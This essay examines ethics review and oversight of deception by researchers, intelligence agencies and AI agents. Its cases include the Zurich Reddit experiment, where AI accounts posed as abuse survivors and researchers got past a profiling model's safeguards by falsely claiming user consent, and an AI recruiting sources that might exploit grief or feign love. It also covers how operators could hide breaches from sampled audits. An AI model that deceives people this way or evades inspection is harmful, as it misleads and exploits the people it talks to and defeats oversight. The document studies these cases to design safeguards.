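A regulator can announce that mystery shoppers will call and still learn how clinics behave, but a psychologist who explains an experiment beforehand may spoil it, because people who know that a test measures conformity try not to conform. Universities therefore let researchers mislead participants, but a committee reviews the plan first, and the researchers normally tell participants the truth afterward, which is called debriefing.

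### What the committee has to decide

An American ethics committee, called an institutional review board, has at least five members. One must come from outside the sciences, and one must have no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may not review it.

When a study involves deception, the review board's members ask whether its question is worth answering, since a badly designed study deceives people for nothing. They also ask whether an honest method would work. Researchers have an incentive to say it wouldn't, but honest methods sometimes do better than expected. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed, knowing that they were talking to an AI. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

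The committee then considers the risks, which in a study of conversation are mostly distress and loss of privacy. It also has to predict whether participants would object on learning the truth. Athabasca University's *Principle E* describes the underlying problem that people might have refused to take part had they known. For low-risk studies, UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) requires that the missing information be unlikely to affect anyone's willingness to participate, and it bars researchers from misleading people about anything that could seriously upset them. A volunteer probably won't mind learning that a study described as being about memory was about attention, but someone who confided in what they believed was a fellow rape survivor probably will mind learning that it was software.

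Ethics committees usually guess whether people would agree to a study if they knew about the deception. Researchers can instead describe the whole plan, including the deception, to people similar to the intended participants and find out how many would agree to it. This comes close to Bok's publicity test, and it costs little compared with most experiments.

### Consent under the Common Rule

The Common Rule governs research on people that most US federal agencies conduct or fund. It normally requires informed consent, but a review board can waive or alter that requirement under five conditions, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2019). The research must involve no more than minimal risk, which roughly means the risks of daily life. It must not be practical to do without the waiver. If the research uses identifiable private information, it must not be practical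 to do without using that information in identifiable form. The waiver must not harm participants' rights and welfare, and participants must get additional information afterward "whenever appropriate." The board must document its finding on each condition.

Studies of "benign behavioral interventions," such as having adults play an online game, can also qualify for an exemption. The text reproduced by the Social Security Administration allows deception only if participants agree in advance to be misled about, or kept unaware of, the research's nature or purposes. UC Santa Barbara gives the example of a study that randomly assigns customers to one of two common tipping policies. The customers know they are in a study that involves deception, but not what the study is about.

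| | Waiver or alteration | Exemption |
|---|---|---|
| What participants know beforehand | Possibly nothing | That the study will mislead them or keep them unaware |
| Permitted risk | No more than minimal | Brief, harmless, painless, and unlikely to offend or do lasting harm |
| Review | The board must document all five conditions | Someone confirms that the study qualifies |
| Information afterward | Whenever appropriate | Not a condition of the exemption |

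SACHRP, the federal advisory committee on research ethics, explained in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that the review is lighter because the risk is low and the advance agreement respects people's autonomy, which leaves little for a full review to add. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* encourages researchers to seek the same kind of agreement even when they apply for a waiver.

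Participants' agreement to be deceived turns what Pozen calls a deep secret into a shallow one, because they know that the researchers are hiding something. The agreement works less well when the researchers are hiding that a conversation partner is a machine. Participants told to expect some deception may guess this immediately, since AI is now the obvious thing to hide in a chat experiment.

The Common Rule also has a much looser waiver for state and local officials who study public benefit programs. It applies only if the research could not practicably be done without the waiver, but it sets no limit on risk and does not require the officials to tell participants anything later. The clinic regulator might qualify if it studied access to Medicaid. A plain compliance check might not count as research, and then no board would have to review it.

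### What debriefing can repair

The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only if the study's significant expected value justifies it and no effective honest alternative is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive participants about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when the person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. Participants may then withdraw their data. The association was still revising the code in August 2026, when the program for its *Ethics Committee Presents* included a session on the current draft.

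Debriefing is supposed to correct false beliefs and remove harm, according to Athabasca University's *Principle H*. Telling people that they believed something false is not always enough. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them scores fixed in advance, and then told them the scores had nothing to do with their performance. Participants given high scores still had a higher opinion of their ability at the task than those given low scores. This difference mostly disappeared only when the researchers also explained how a false impression can outlast the evidence for it.

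Careful debriefing can reduce the effects of deception. Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy showed people invented news stories about Covid-19, debriefed them in detail and followed up with 1,547 of them a week later. Belief in the fake stories had declined, and the stories' small effects on people's health plans had disappeared. The participants knew from the start that they were in a study, and the researchers knew which stories each of them had read.

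Most people who take part in deceptive experiments say afterward that they don't resent it. The best-known figures come from Stanley Milgram, who in the early 1960s ordered people to give what they thought were painful electric shocks to a stranger. When he later surveyed participants, 84 percent said they were glad to have taken part and about 1 percent said they were sorry. But Milgram was asking about his own experiment, and many participants had left his laboratory still believing they had hurt someone. In 1998 Nicholas Epley and Chuck Huff found that students reported little distress about being in a deceptive study. Those who learned of the deception became more suspicious of psychology experiments and remained so three months later.

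Debriefing after deception by an AI agent has to correct both what the agent said and the belief that a human said it. A person may have changed his mind because he believed a stranger was describing her own experience. If he learns only that "some accounts were AI," he can't tell which of his opinions to reconsider.

### The University of Zurich experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that University of Zurich researchers used the forum from November 2024 to March 2025 to test how well AI could change people's minds. They created 34 accounts, but Reddit's spam filters hid 21 of them from other users, according to early coverage reposted by Administrata. heise online's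 *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers acknowledged the remaining 13 in their own post.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments, many of them while posing as invented people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces some of them. One account claimed to be a man whom a 22-year-old woman had abused when he was 15. Another wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

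For some replies, a separate model first read the user's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers told this model that the users "have provided informed consent" and that it shouldn't worry about ethics or privacy. The users had not consented. The researchers probably added the line to keep the model from refusing, and it shows how easily a principal can bypass a model's safeguards by claiming an approval that doesn't exist.

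The comments earned 137 deltas. The Decoder reports that personalized comments did best, with a success rate of 18 percent, and that users didn't notice the AI. Comments written without a personal profile did almost as well, ranking around the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The profiling intruded on people's privacy for little gain in persuasion, although the researchers couldn't have known that in advance. Deltas are also a weak measure of belief, because they record what someone concedes in a debate. The researchers couldn't ask people a month later whether they still agreed, because they didn't know they were in a study.

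The university's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024. The study was one of four proposed and the only one that used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging." The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers told users nothing beforehand and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. The spokesperson said the committee's assessments are recommendations and not legally binding.

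The lead researcher left the university in September 2024, after the review but before the experiment began, and the university says that none of its researchers or students were working on the project by then. The AI Incident Database's *University of Zurich researchers* records an allegation that the team departed from the approved protocol without a new review. The forum's moderators say that the committee had seen a plan for arguments based on users' values and that the researchers later switched to personalized ones, which would mean the committee never assessed the profiling of users.

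Forum members learned about the experiment on 26 April 2025, when the moderators published a post based on a message from the researchers. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces the message, in which the researchers apologized for breaking the rules, argued that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible" and said they had read each comment to make sure it wasn't harmful. This manual check guarded against threats or dangerous advice, but it didn't stop the comments that posed as a rape survivor's, because the researchers saw no harm in that persona.

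The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people on the forum would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether it could function if they didn't. Some readers of Retraction Watch defended the experiment, saying that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym and an argument is equally good whoever writes it. That defense is fair for comments that consist only of argument, but a man's account of his own abuse is testimony, and readers give it weight because they think it happened.

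The university at first defended the project. The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were "minimal" and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Within days, Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands," and the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and permanently stopped using the data. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

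Swissinfo reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but did not yet know whether to investigate the university or individual researchers. By late 2026 there was little sign of a public outcome from her office, the university's inquiry or Reddit's legal demands. The university refused to identify the researchers, so the users they had deceived did not know whom to hold responsible.

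The Common Rule did not apply in Zurich, but a board applying its waiver conditions would have struggled to approve the experiment. Someone could argue that the risk was minimal because Reddit users meet liars every day. The practicability condition is harder to satisfy, because the Zurich team never asked the moderators, who had helped more than a dozen research teams before. The moderators might have refused, but a likely refusal doesn't make asking impracticable, and the board should count it against the study as evidence that participants would object.

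### Players, chatbot users and scammers

Other researchers have studied deception with participants who agreed to it. Wellyanto and colleagues' university classified the all-human part of the Personal Imitation Game as exempt under the Common Rule. The 30 players signed consent forms and knew the rules, so a player whose friend fooled him had agreed to that deception. Afterward, the researchers interviewed the players and explained the study's purpose. The later rounds with an AI hid something the rules did not cover, so a committee could not treat consent to the game alone as consent to the AI.

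*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 participants in which the hidden fact was a chatbot's purpose. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

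The small effect doesn't contradict the Zurich results, since people on r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments and so resembled the group that had the open conversation. But it weakens the case for hiding an AI's persuasive purpose, because researchers studying how well AI persuades can get a far larger effect by telling people what the AI is about to do. Kalla's experiment did not test what happens when participants think the AI is a person, so it does not rebut that part of the Zurich team's argument.

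Researchers cannot ask a scammer for consent without ending the experiment. In 2025 Hossein Siadati and colleagues reported on a system that used AI to keep scammers talking and obtain details such as the bank accounts they use to collect money. Over five months it started more than 2,600 exchanges. Slightly fewer than half of the scammers answered its first message, and the system obtained sensitive financial information in about 32 percent of the exchanges in which scammers engaged.

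An ethics committee could reasonably waive consent for a study like this. A scammer has no legitimate interest in finding a real victim, and would not reveal the account numbers in response to honest questions. But criminal groups in Southeast Asia have forced many thousands of trafficked people to run scams. Some guards beat workers who miss their targets, so a bot that wastes a worker's week might get him hurt. The committee could limit the length of each conversation, forbid the bot to provoke threats, and require a human to take over if the other person asks for help. It should also require evidence that an address belongs to a scammer before the bot writes to it, because criminals often send messages from an innocent person's hijacked account.

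Debriefing the scammers would tell them which accounts the police or banks now know about. The researchers can publish the method and results instead, but publication doesn't correct any individual's false belief. A committee can accept leaving a fraudster deceived, but this would be a poor precedent for research on people who have done nothing wrong.

### Company review boards

Most organizations that deploy AI agents are not universities, and the Common Rule doesn't cover a company's privately funded experiments on its customers. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether happier or sadder posts affected what they wrote. When the study appeared in 2014, it emerged that Cornell University's board had not reviewed it, because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers only worked with the results. Facebook later admitted that it had handled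 the study badly, and it set up a review group of its own employees.

A company's own reviewers can read the system's instructions, see what it sends and stop it the same day, while a university board usually works from a written description. But the company pays these reviewers and gains from the deployment. Outside members help only if the company has to listen to them. In 2022 the AI ethics board of Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police, voted 8–4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

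Companies can also hire an independent commercial board, as many drug companies do, but the board then depends on their fees. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office tested three of these boards with a fictitious study of a surgical gel. Two rejected it, and a member of one called it the riskiest thing he had seen. The third approved it unanimously, and a sponsor free to choose its board could have gone to that one.

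Company review boards are worth having for low-risk tests, such as disclosed customer service trials. For an agent that deceives the public, someone outside the company should appoint the reviewers. The company should pay them a fixed fee whatever they decide, and it should have to accept a refusal. The reviewers should also publish a short reason for each decision.

### What carries over to AI agents

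Review before the first conversation suits AI agents better than people, because the committee can first ask for test results, such as those from conversations with simulated participants who become upset. The committee's questions about value, honest alternatives, risk and likely objections apply unchanged, as does the Common Rule's requirement that it record its findings. The APA's ban on deception where severe distress is likely should cover any agent that talks to the public.

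Like a police approval, the committee's approval must identify the model version, instructions and cover identity, and it should list the personal data the agent may use. Under the Common Rule, researchers must get approval before changing a study, except to remove an immediate danger to participants. For an AI agent, a supplier's update to the model or a new line in the instructions counts as a change. The Zurich project also shows that an approval should lapse when the person responsible for it leaves the institution, because the committee then has nobody to supervise.

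Committees should judge the total risk as well as the risk to each person, because two studies with the same individual risk can harm very different numbers of people. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 causes serious distress. A laboratory study with 20 participants would have about a 2 percent chance of harming anyone, but an AI agent that held 100,000 conversations would harm about 100 people.

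Ethics review fails as a safeguard when an agent keeps learning from its conversations, because the committee approved an earlier version of it. Freezing the agent between reviews solves this, though the agent then performs somewhat worse. Review also fails when the reviewers work for whoever gains from the deception, or when the principal can ignore them, as the Zurich team did.

Researchers have to arrange a way to reach people for debriefing before a study starts. The Zurich team could have sent a private message to every user its accounts had answered, with the comment attached, but on a forum with millions of members it could not have found everyone who read the false testimony without replying. The ethics committee should forbid an agent to invent personal experiences if its words will reach people whom nobody can contact, even if the committee allows the agent not to disclose that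 it is an AI.

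## Intelligence cover identities, their records and their audit

Researchers normally tell participants about a deception once a study ends, but intelligence agencies hope the people they deceive will never find out. Protecting those people therefore depends on what records the agency keeps of its cover identities and whether an outsider can check them.

### How agencies build a cover

An officer under official cover holds a nominal government job, usually at an embassy. If he is an accredited diplomat, the host country can expel him but can't prosecute him. An officer under non-official cover poses as someone with no connection to the government, such as a consultant, and can be prosecuted. In 2010 the FBI arrested ten Russian agents in the United States, several of whom had lived there for years under false names. They got home within weeks only because the two governments exchanged prisoners.

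A false employer has to withstand a phone call or a search of public records. The CIA officer Valerie Plame named Brewster-Jennings & Associates as her employer when she made a political donation. After a newspaper column exposed her in 2003, reporters found the donation record and identified the firm as a CIA front, which put anyone else who had used it at risk. AI personas could have the same weakness on a larger scale, since one traced phone number or payment card might connect hundreds of them.

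A cover identity can also hurt the real person it came from. A 2013 police review found that a London undercover unit had used 106 identities over 40 years, and that 42 of them had probably come from dead children. Software that invents names, faces and jobs could copy a living person by accident, so someone should check each persona against real people before an agency uses it.

### Joining organizations in the United States

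In the mid-1970s, Congress and a presidential commission revealed that the CIA had sent people into peace groups in Washington in the late 1960s. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, now restricts what it calls undisclosed participation. Nobody acting for an intelligence agency may join an organization in the United States without telling the organization's officials about the connection, unless the agency follows procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The agency's head or a delegate must also find that the secrecy is essential to a lawful purpose.

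The order also forbids undisclosed participation meant to influence the organization or its members. It makes exceptions for lawful FBI investigations and for groups made up mainly of foreigners, if the agency reasonably believes the group acts for a foreign power.

An agency would have trouble arguing that the order doesn't cover an AI persona, because the agency would be joining organizations through its software. A private chat with one scientist is not participation in an organization, but membership in a professional society's online forum probably is. The ban on influence concerns the agency's purpose, and that test worked well enough when an agency could place one or two people in a group. But 200 personas in a society of 500 members may decide its elections even if the agency only wanted to listen. The procedures should therefore cap the number of personas in any one organization.

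### Roles that spies may not borrow

In 1976 the Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies, reported that about 50 American journalists or media employees had had secret relationships with the CIA. Such arrangements give foreign governments and armed groups a reason to treat any reporter as a spy. The CIA announced that year that it would stop paying accredited American correspondents for secret work. A 1996 statute made it national policy not to use them as intelligence sources, although the president or the head of US intelligence can waive this policy in particular cases. The statute protects real correspondents but does not clearly stop an agency from inventing a correspondent as a cover identity.

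The same committee learned of 14 arrangements in which the CIA had used 21 American clergy or missionaries. In 1976 the CIA also gave up secret paid relationships with them, but as a matter of its own policy.

The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers to poorer countries, has kept intelligence officers out since its early years and never accepts anyone who has worked for the CIA. It adopted this rule as a precaution because volunteers often live alone in villages where a rumor of spying could endanger them. In 2007, an American embassy official in Bolivia asked volunteers to report on Cubans and Venezuelans they met. The embassy later admitted that this was against policy.

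The most recent ban, on using vaccination programs, followed the worst harm. In 2011 the CIA had a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad to try to get DNA from children in the house where it suspected Osama bin Laden was living. Newspapers revealed the ruse that July. The next year Taliban commanders banned polio vaccination in parts of northwestern Pakistan, and in December gunmen killed at least eight vaccination workers within days. People had been suspicious of vaccinators before the ruse, but the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann found that after the news broke, vaccination rates fell more where Islamist parties had more support. In 2014 the White House disclosed that the CIA's director had forbidden any operational use of vaccination programs.

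Such covers mostly harm the people who really do these jobs and those who depend on them. An official who weighs the intrusion on one target against the value of the intelligence will tend to overlook that harm, so a flat ban works better than case-by-case judgment. For AI agents, the list of barred covers should also include roles in which people now confide in software, such as health chatbots and crisis lines. A filter can search a persona's instructions for barred occupations, but it also has to check the conversations, because a model may generate a false profession that isn't in its instructions.

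### Punishing people who expose a cover

In 1975 gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, after a magazine had named him, though the gunmen may have identified him some other way. Congress passed the Intelligence Identities Protection Act in 1982, after former CIA officer Philip Agee and others had spent several years publishing officers' names. Someone with authorized access to classified information that identifies a covert agent can now get up to 15 years in prison for deliberately revealing the agent's identity. People without such access face up to three years, but only for a pattern of activities intended to expose covert agents, which leaves room for ordinary reporting.

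Prosecutors have rarely used the Intelligence Identities Protection Act. They charged nobody under it for exposing the CIA officer Valerie Plame. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who gave a reporter a colleague's name, pleaded guilty to violating the Act in 2012 and received a 30-month prison sentence.

The Act's definition of a covert agent covers people, not software, and Congress has little reason to extend it. A chat program cannot be physically harmed if it is exposed, and a threat of prison would discourage the researchers and reporters most likely to discover an AI persona. Exposure could endanger human sources who had been talking to the persona, but the Act already protects many of them.

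### Australia's assumed identities law

Australia's Crimes Act 1914 publicly sets out how police and intelligence agencies create, keep track of and end cover identities. For example, the Australian Federal Police might want an officer to pose as a shipping clerk named Daniel Marsh.

Each cover identity requires a separate written application to the agency's chief officer. The applicant explains who will use the identity, why the agency needs it, which documents the user will carry and, if known, which investigation it is for. The chief officer or a delegate may approve the application if there are reasonable grounds to think the identity is necessary for a permitted purpose, such as investigating crime, and the risk that the officer will abuse it is minimal. A civilian may get an identity only if using an officer would be impossible or impracticable, and an officer must then supervise the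 civilian.

The written authority allows the agency to request documents. Federal bodies, such as the passport office, must supply them, but a bank may refuse. A false entry in a register of births requires an order from the Supreme Court of the state or territory. The officer commits no offense by using Marsh's documents on duty, but this protection does not cover activities that require a qualification he lacks, such as flying a plane on a false pilot's license.

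For each cover identity, the agency must record the authority for it, the real person using it, the documents the agency requested, the general nature of the duties performed under it and the financial transactions made with it. An auditor checks these records at least every six months and once more after the identity ends. The auditor may work for the agency but can't be someone who granted the authority or used one of the identities under audit. A police chief must also review each authority at least once a year and cancel it if it is no longer necessary, after which the agency asks the issuing bodies to cancel the identity documents.

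An officer who uses a cover identity's documents for private purposes can go to prison for two years. Police agencies report the number of authorities they grant, and any fraud an audit finds, to a minister, who presents the report to Parliament. Intelligence agencies report to an independent inspector-general.

This procedure makes it hard for an agency to lose track of its false identities, but nobody outside the agency has to approve most of them. The audit mainly covers the paperwork, so it could show that Marsh bought a car but not what he told the car's owner. An AI persona that exists only in a messaging app may need no passport or birth record, so it would also avoid outside review by a passport office or court.

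### Inspecting every undercover unit

In late 2023 the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, ordered the first nationwide review devoted to undercover officers, and IPCO visited every British undercover unit in 2024 as part of it. The inspectors interviewed staff, completed a questionnaire written for the review and examined a selection of operations, including the authorizations and risk assessments. They reported good compliance, often in high-risk operations, and made 17 recommendations, which the chief constable who leads on undercover policing fully endorsed. IPCO gave the detailed findings to a police working group and did not list the recommendations in its annual report, so the public can't check whether forces have followed them.

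Such a review can show whether staff understand the rules and whether the files are in order, but it depends on the reviewers seeing the right files. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied Leveson certain documents, the first refusal of this kind by a public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and got them in September 2024.

### Agent X

An agency can also defeat an inspection by giving false answers. Agent X was a violent neo-Nazi who informed on extremists for MI5, Britain's domestic security service. A BBC investigation found that he had abused two former partners and, to terrorize one of them, known publicly as Beth, had told her that he worked for MI5 (The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026)).

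MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny who its informants are. Confirmation could get an informant killed, and if MI5 denied some cases, its silence about others would look like an admission. In June 2020, however, MI5's head of communications phoned the BBC reporter Daniel De Simone to persuade him to leave X out of a story, and told him that X was an informant. He repeated this over a series of calls, some of them 40 minutes long.

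In January 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying X. A senior MI5 officer, Witness A, stated that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's role to De Simone. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represented the BBC in the secret part of the case and asked for notes of the calls. The government replied that there were none, and that any departure from the policy of neither confirming nor denying would have been recorded. It also said that MI5 had no policy of writing up all calls with journalists, but MI5's media policy required this.

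Three senior judges later examined these answers in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* and pointed out that the lack of notes should have made MI5 less confident about what its officer had said (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025). De Simone could not correct the answers because they were secret. The tribunal that heard Beth's claim against MI5 also relied on the false account.

IPCO's inspectors came closer to the truth in August 2022, when they found a record in MI5's file that permitted the officer to tell De Simone about X if necessary, and concluded that he had done so. They also found serious failings in how MI5 managed the risk X posed to women, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings’ by MI5 to manage the risks*. The inspectors choose cases from a complete list of informants that MI5 gives them before each inspection, but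 they had not reviewed X's case before the BBC began asking about him, according to IPCO (2025).

MI5 saw a draft of the inspection report in February 2023 and denied having told De Simone. That December, Leveson wrote that the records justified the inspectors' conclusion and asked for any documents that contradicted it. MI5 had none from the time of the calls, but it sent firm assurances and the evidence it had prepared for the High Court, and IPCO removed the finding. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* identified three falsehoods in the final version, including a claim that De Simone's witness statement confirmed MI5's account. IPCO admitted that this claim was its own interpretation of the statement, but blamed MI5's assurances for the other two falsehoods.

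The false account was exposed because De Simone had kept notes and a recording. Government lawyers heard the recording in December 2024, and MI5 apologized to the court the next month. An internal investigation and an outside review both concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the court. Neither had asked De Simone what the officer told him, and Carr and colleagues held that those conclusions could not be relied on.

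The Prime Minister then directed the Commissioner, Leveson, to investigate, and Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led the inquiry (IPCO's *Agent X Investigation*). His team reviewed many documents beyond those the courts had received, according to IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025).

Goldring's report appeared in July 2026. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the officer knew throughout that he had revealed X's role, and others at MI5 knew too but let a false account take hold. X's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry, certainly before MI5 assured IPCO a second time. Goldring also found that nobody had properly authorized the disclosure. In 2025, after seeing evidence of the permission in MI5's records, the judges had described it as authorized.

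According to the law firm Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026), Goldring concluded that one senior officer had repeatedly told "lies" and that another had misrepresented what he had been told. Beth's lawyers said the findings showed this was more than an unfortunate error (Centre for Women's Justice, *CWJ responds to inspectorate's findings that MI5 'lied' to courts*).

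Leveson said, "Failings of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability." Judges, special advocates and inspectors can examine only what an agency shows them or what they know to ask for. In this case, both the advocates and the inspectors suspected the truth from the documents, but neither could confirm it when faced with a flat denial.

The consequences for MI5 have been mild. Lawless (2026) reports in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that MI5 apologized to Beth and paid her compensation, and that the Home Secretary promised tighter oversight. But in November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest, although police could still pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors. The court reasoned in part that a fine would divert money from fighting terrorism. In *Spies and judges*,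 the legal commentator David Allen Green answers that courts routinely fine water companies that could have spent the money on preventing pollution. He accepts, though, that the judges could not simply adopt Goldring's disputed findings as their own.

If an AI agent had talked to De Simone, its log could have settled what it told him. But the larger problem was that the inspectors withdrew a correct finding despite good documentary evidence, and a log would not have solved that. An inspector of AI agents should keep a finding that rests on documents until the agency produces better documents. Where it is safe, the inspector should also ask the person the agent talked to, who may have the only copy of the conversation that the agency doesn't control.

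### Proposals for AI in human intelligence

In 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, published *The Digital Case Officer*, which supports using AI to find and befriend potential spies online but describes serious risks. An AI might calculate that the quickest way to recruit someone is to exploit a personal tragedy, or it might pretend to be in love with him. A source who learns that he risked his life for a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating. If a foreign government catches and executes the source, it may be unclear whether the programmer, the supervising officer or the agency's director should be held responsible.

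The paper's main safeguard is that a person must make the important decisions, such as choosing a target, formally recruiting him and giving him dangerous tasks. One named officer would answer for everything the AI did, and the system would log every message and be able to explain why it chose a target. A second officer would watch for foreign services trying to manipulate the AI. Technical experts would audit the training data and logs, and Congress might require agencies to notify its intelligence committees when they use such systems.

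These safeguards leave a gap between choosing a target and recruiting him, because the paper would let the AI engage potential sources by itself. Much of the deception happens during that period, and the AI could cultivate a person for months and then drop him before anyone decides whether to recruit him. An officer should also have to review the relationship after a fixed number of messages. The requirement to explain a choice of target is also hard to meet, because a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong. The auditors SCSP suggests include the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog that lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members.

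Inspectors at Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) have started by asking how AI changes an agency's intrusion on its targets and on bystanders. The questions help them learn what agencies are doing, but do not yet amount to rules about what an AI agent may do.

### Identifiers and sealed registers

Most research on identifying AI agents is meant to help honest agents prove who they are. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of a system an identifier linked to information such as past incidents involving it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes that users digitally sign a statement of which agent acts for them and what it may do.

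Verifiable credentials let people check such statements. An issuer, such as a regulator, uses a secret key to sign a statement about an agent. Anyone who is shown the statement can use the issuer's public key to confirm that the issuer signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Some versions let the agent prove a single fact, such as that a licensed body runs it, without revealing which body.

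A covert agent can't show a credential without revealing itself. A sealed register would keep the information from the public but let an inspector see it. License plates work similarly, since other drivers see a number and the police can find the owner. An AI caller that says it is an AI but hides its principal could give its register number when asked. An undisclosed agent would show nothing, and an inspector would look it up by its account name or phone number.

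Before the agent's first message, the principal would file an entry listing the persona's name and accounts, the model version, its instructions, the approval and the officer responsible. The register would compute a hash of the entry, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter, and publish only the hash and the date. Random digits in each entry would prevent outsiders from guessing its contents and testing the guess against the hash. If someone complained about an account, the inspector could find the entry, recompute the hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that nobody had written or changed the entry after the complaint.

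If an inspector finds no entry for an account in the register, the account may have nothing to do with the government, or an agency may have failed to register it. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the register with records that the agency doesn't control, such as a model supplier's bills, and the law would have to penalize the use of unregistered agents.

A complete list of covert personas would also attract foreign spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from Beijing because China could compare those records with a list of embassy staff. Each agency should therefore encrypt and store its own entries, and the inspector should also have a key. An agency with the only key could refuse the inspector access, as the Foreign Secretary did.

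### How many conversations an inspector has to read

An inspector cannot read a million conversations but can check a random sample for breaches. If a share p of the conversations break the rules, the chance that a random sample of n conversations includes no breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. When 1 percent break the rules, the inspector must read 299 conversations to have at least a 95 percent chance of finding a breach. When 0.1 percent break them, the inspector must read 2,995. At ten minutes per conversation, the first sample takes about 50 hours to read and the second about 500.

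These numbers hardly depend on the total, so 299 is enough for 100,000 conversations or for ten million. But if the inspector finds no breaches, he can conclude only that the breach rate is probably below 1 percent. In ten million conversations, that could still mean almost 100,000 breaches.

The calculation assumes that the inspector draws the sample from every conversation and recognizes each breach he reads.

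| Situation | Chance that 299 records reveal a breach | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% break the rules and the reviewer recognizes every breach | 95% | 299 |
| 1% break the rules and the reviewer recognizes half | 78% | 598 |
| 1% break the rules and the reviewer recognizes one in ten | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.1% break the rules and the reviewer recognizes every breach | 26% | 2,995 |
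| The operator removes every breach first | 0% | No number is enough |

An operator who chooses which records the inspector sees can leave out the bad ones, and a larger sample then only makes the false result look more convincing. Even if the operator hides only 900 of the 1,000 conversations that break the rules, out of 100,000 in total, a sample of 299 has about a 26 percent chance of finding any of the other 100. To prevent this, the agency should send the inspector a hash of each conversation as it ends. The inspector can then pick conversations at random from the full list and check whether any are missing or altered.

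It is harder to ensure that reviewers recognize a breach. A message that offers sympathy looks kind to a reviewer who doesn't know that the target's wife has just died and that the agent is using his grief. The reviewer therefore needs to see the target's file, the approval and the earlier messages. The inspectorate can measure how often its reviewers miss breaches by secretly adding conversations with known breaches to their samples. A reviewer who misses half of them needs to read at least twice as many records to have the same chance of finding a breach as one who misses none. If all reviewers miss a certain type of breach, they won't find it by reading more records.

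Whether inspectors sample conversations or operations also affects their chance of finding breaches. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 personas and all the breaches come from ten of them. Inspectors who select 20 personas at random and read every word have only about an 18 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. They should sample some conversations from across all the personas and spend the rest of their time on those that look riskiest.

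### What carries over to AI agents

Australia requires a separate application for each cover identity and bars people from auditing identities they approved or used. Both rules should apply to AI personas. The bans on using certain occupations as cover also apply unchanged, since a fake vaccinator does the same damage to real vaccinators whether the impostor is a person or a machine.

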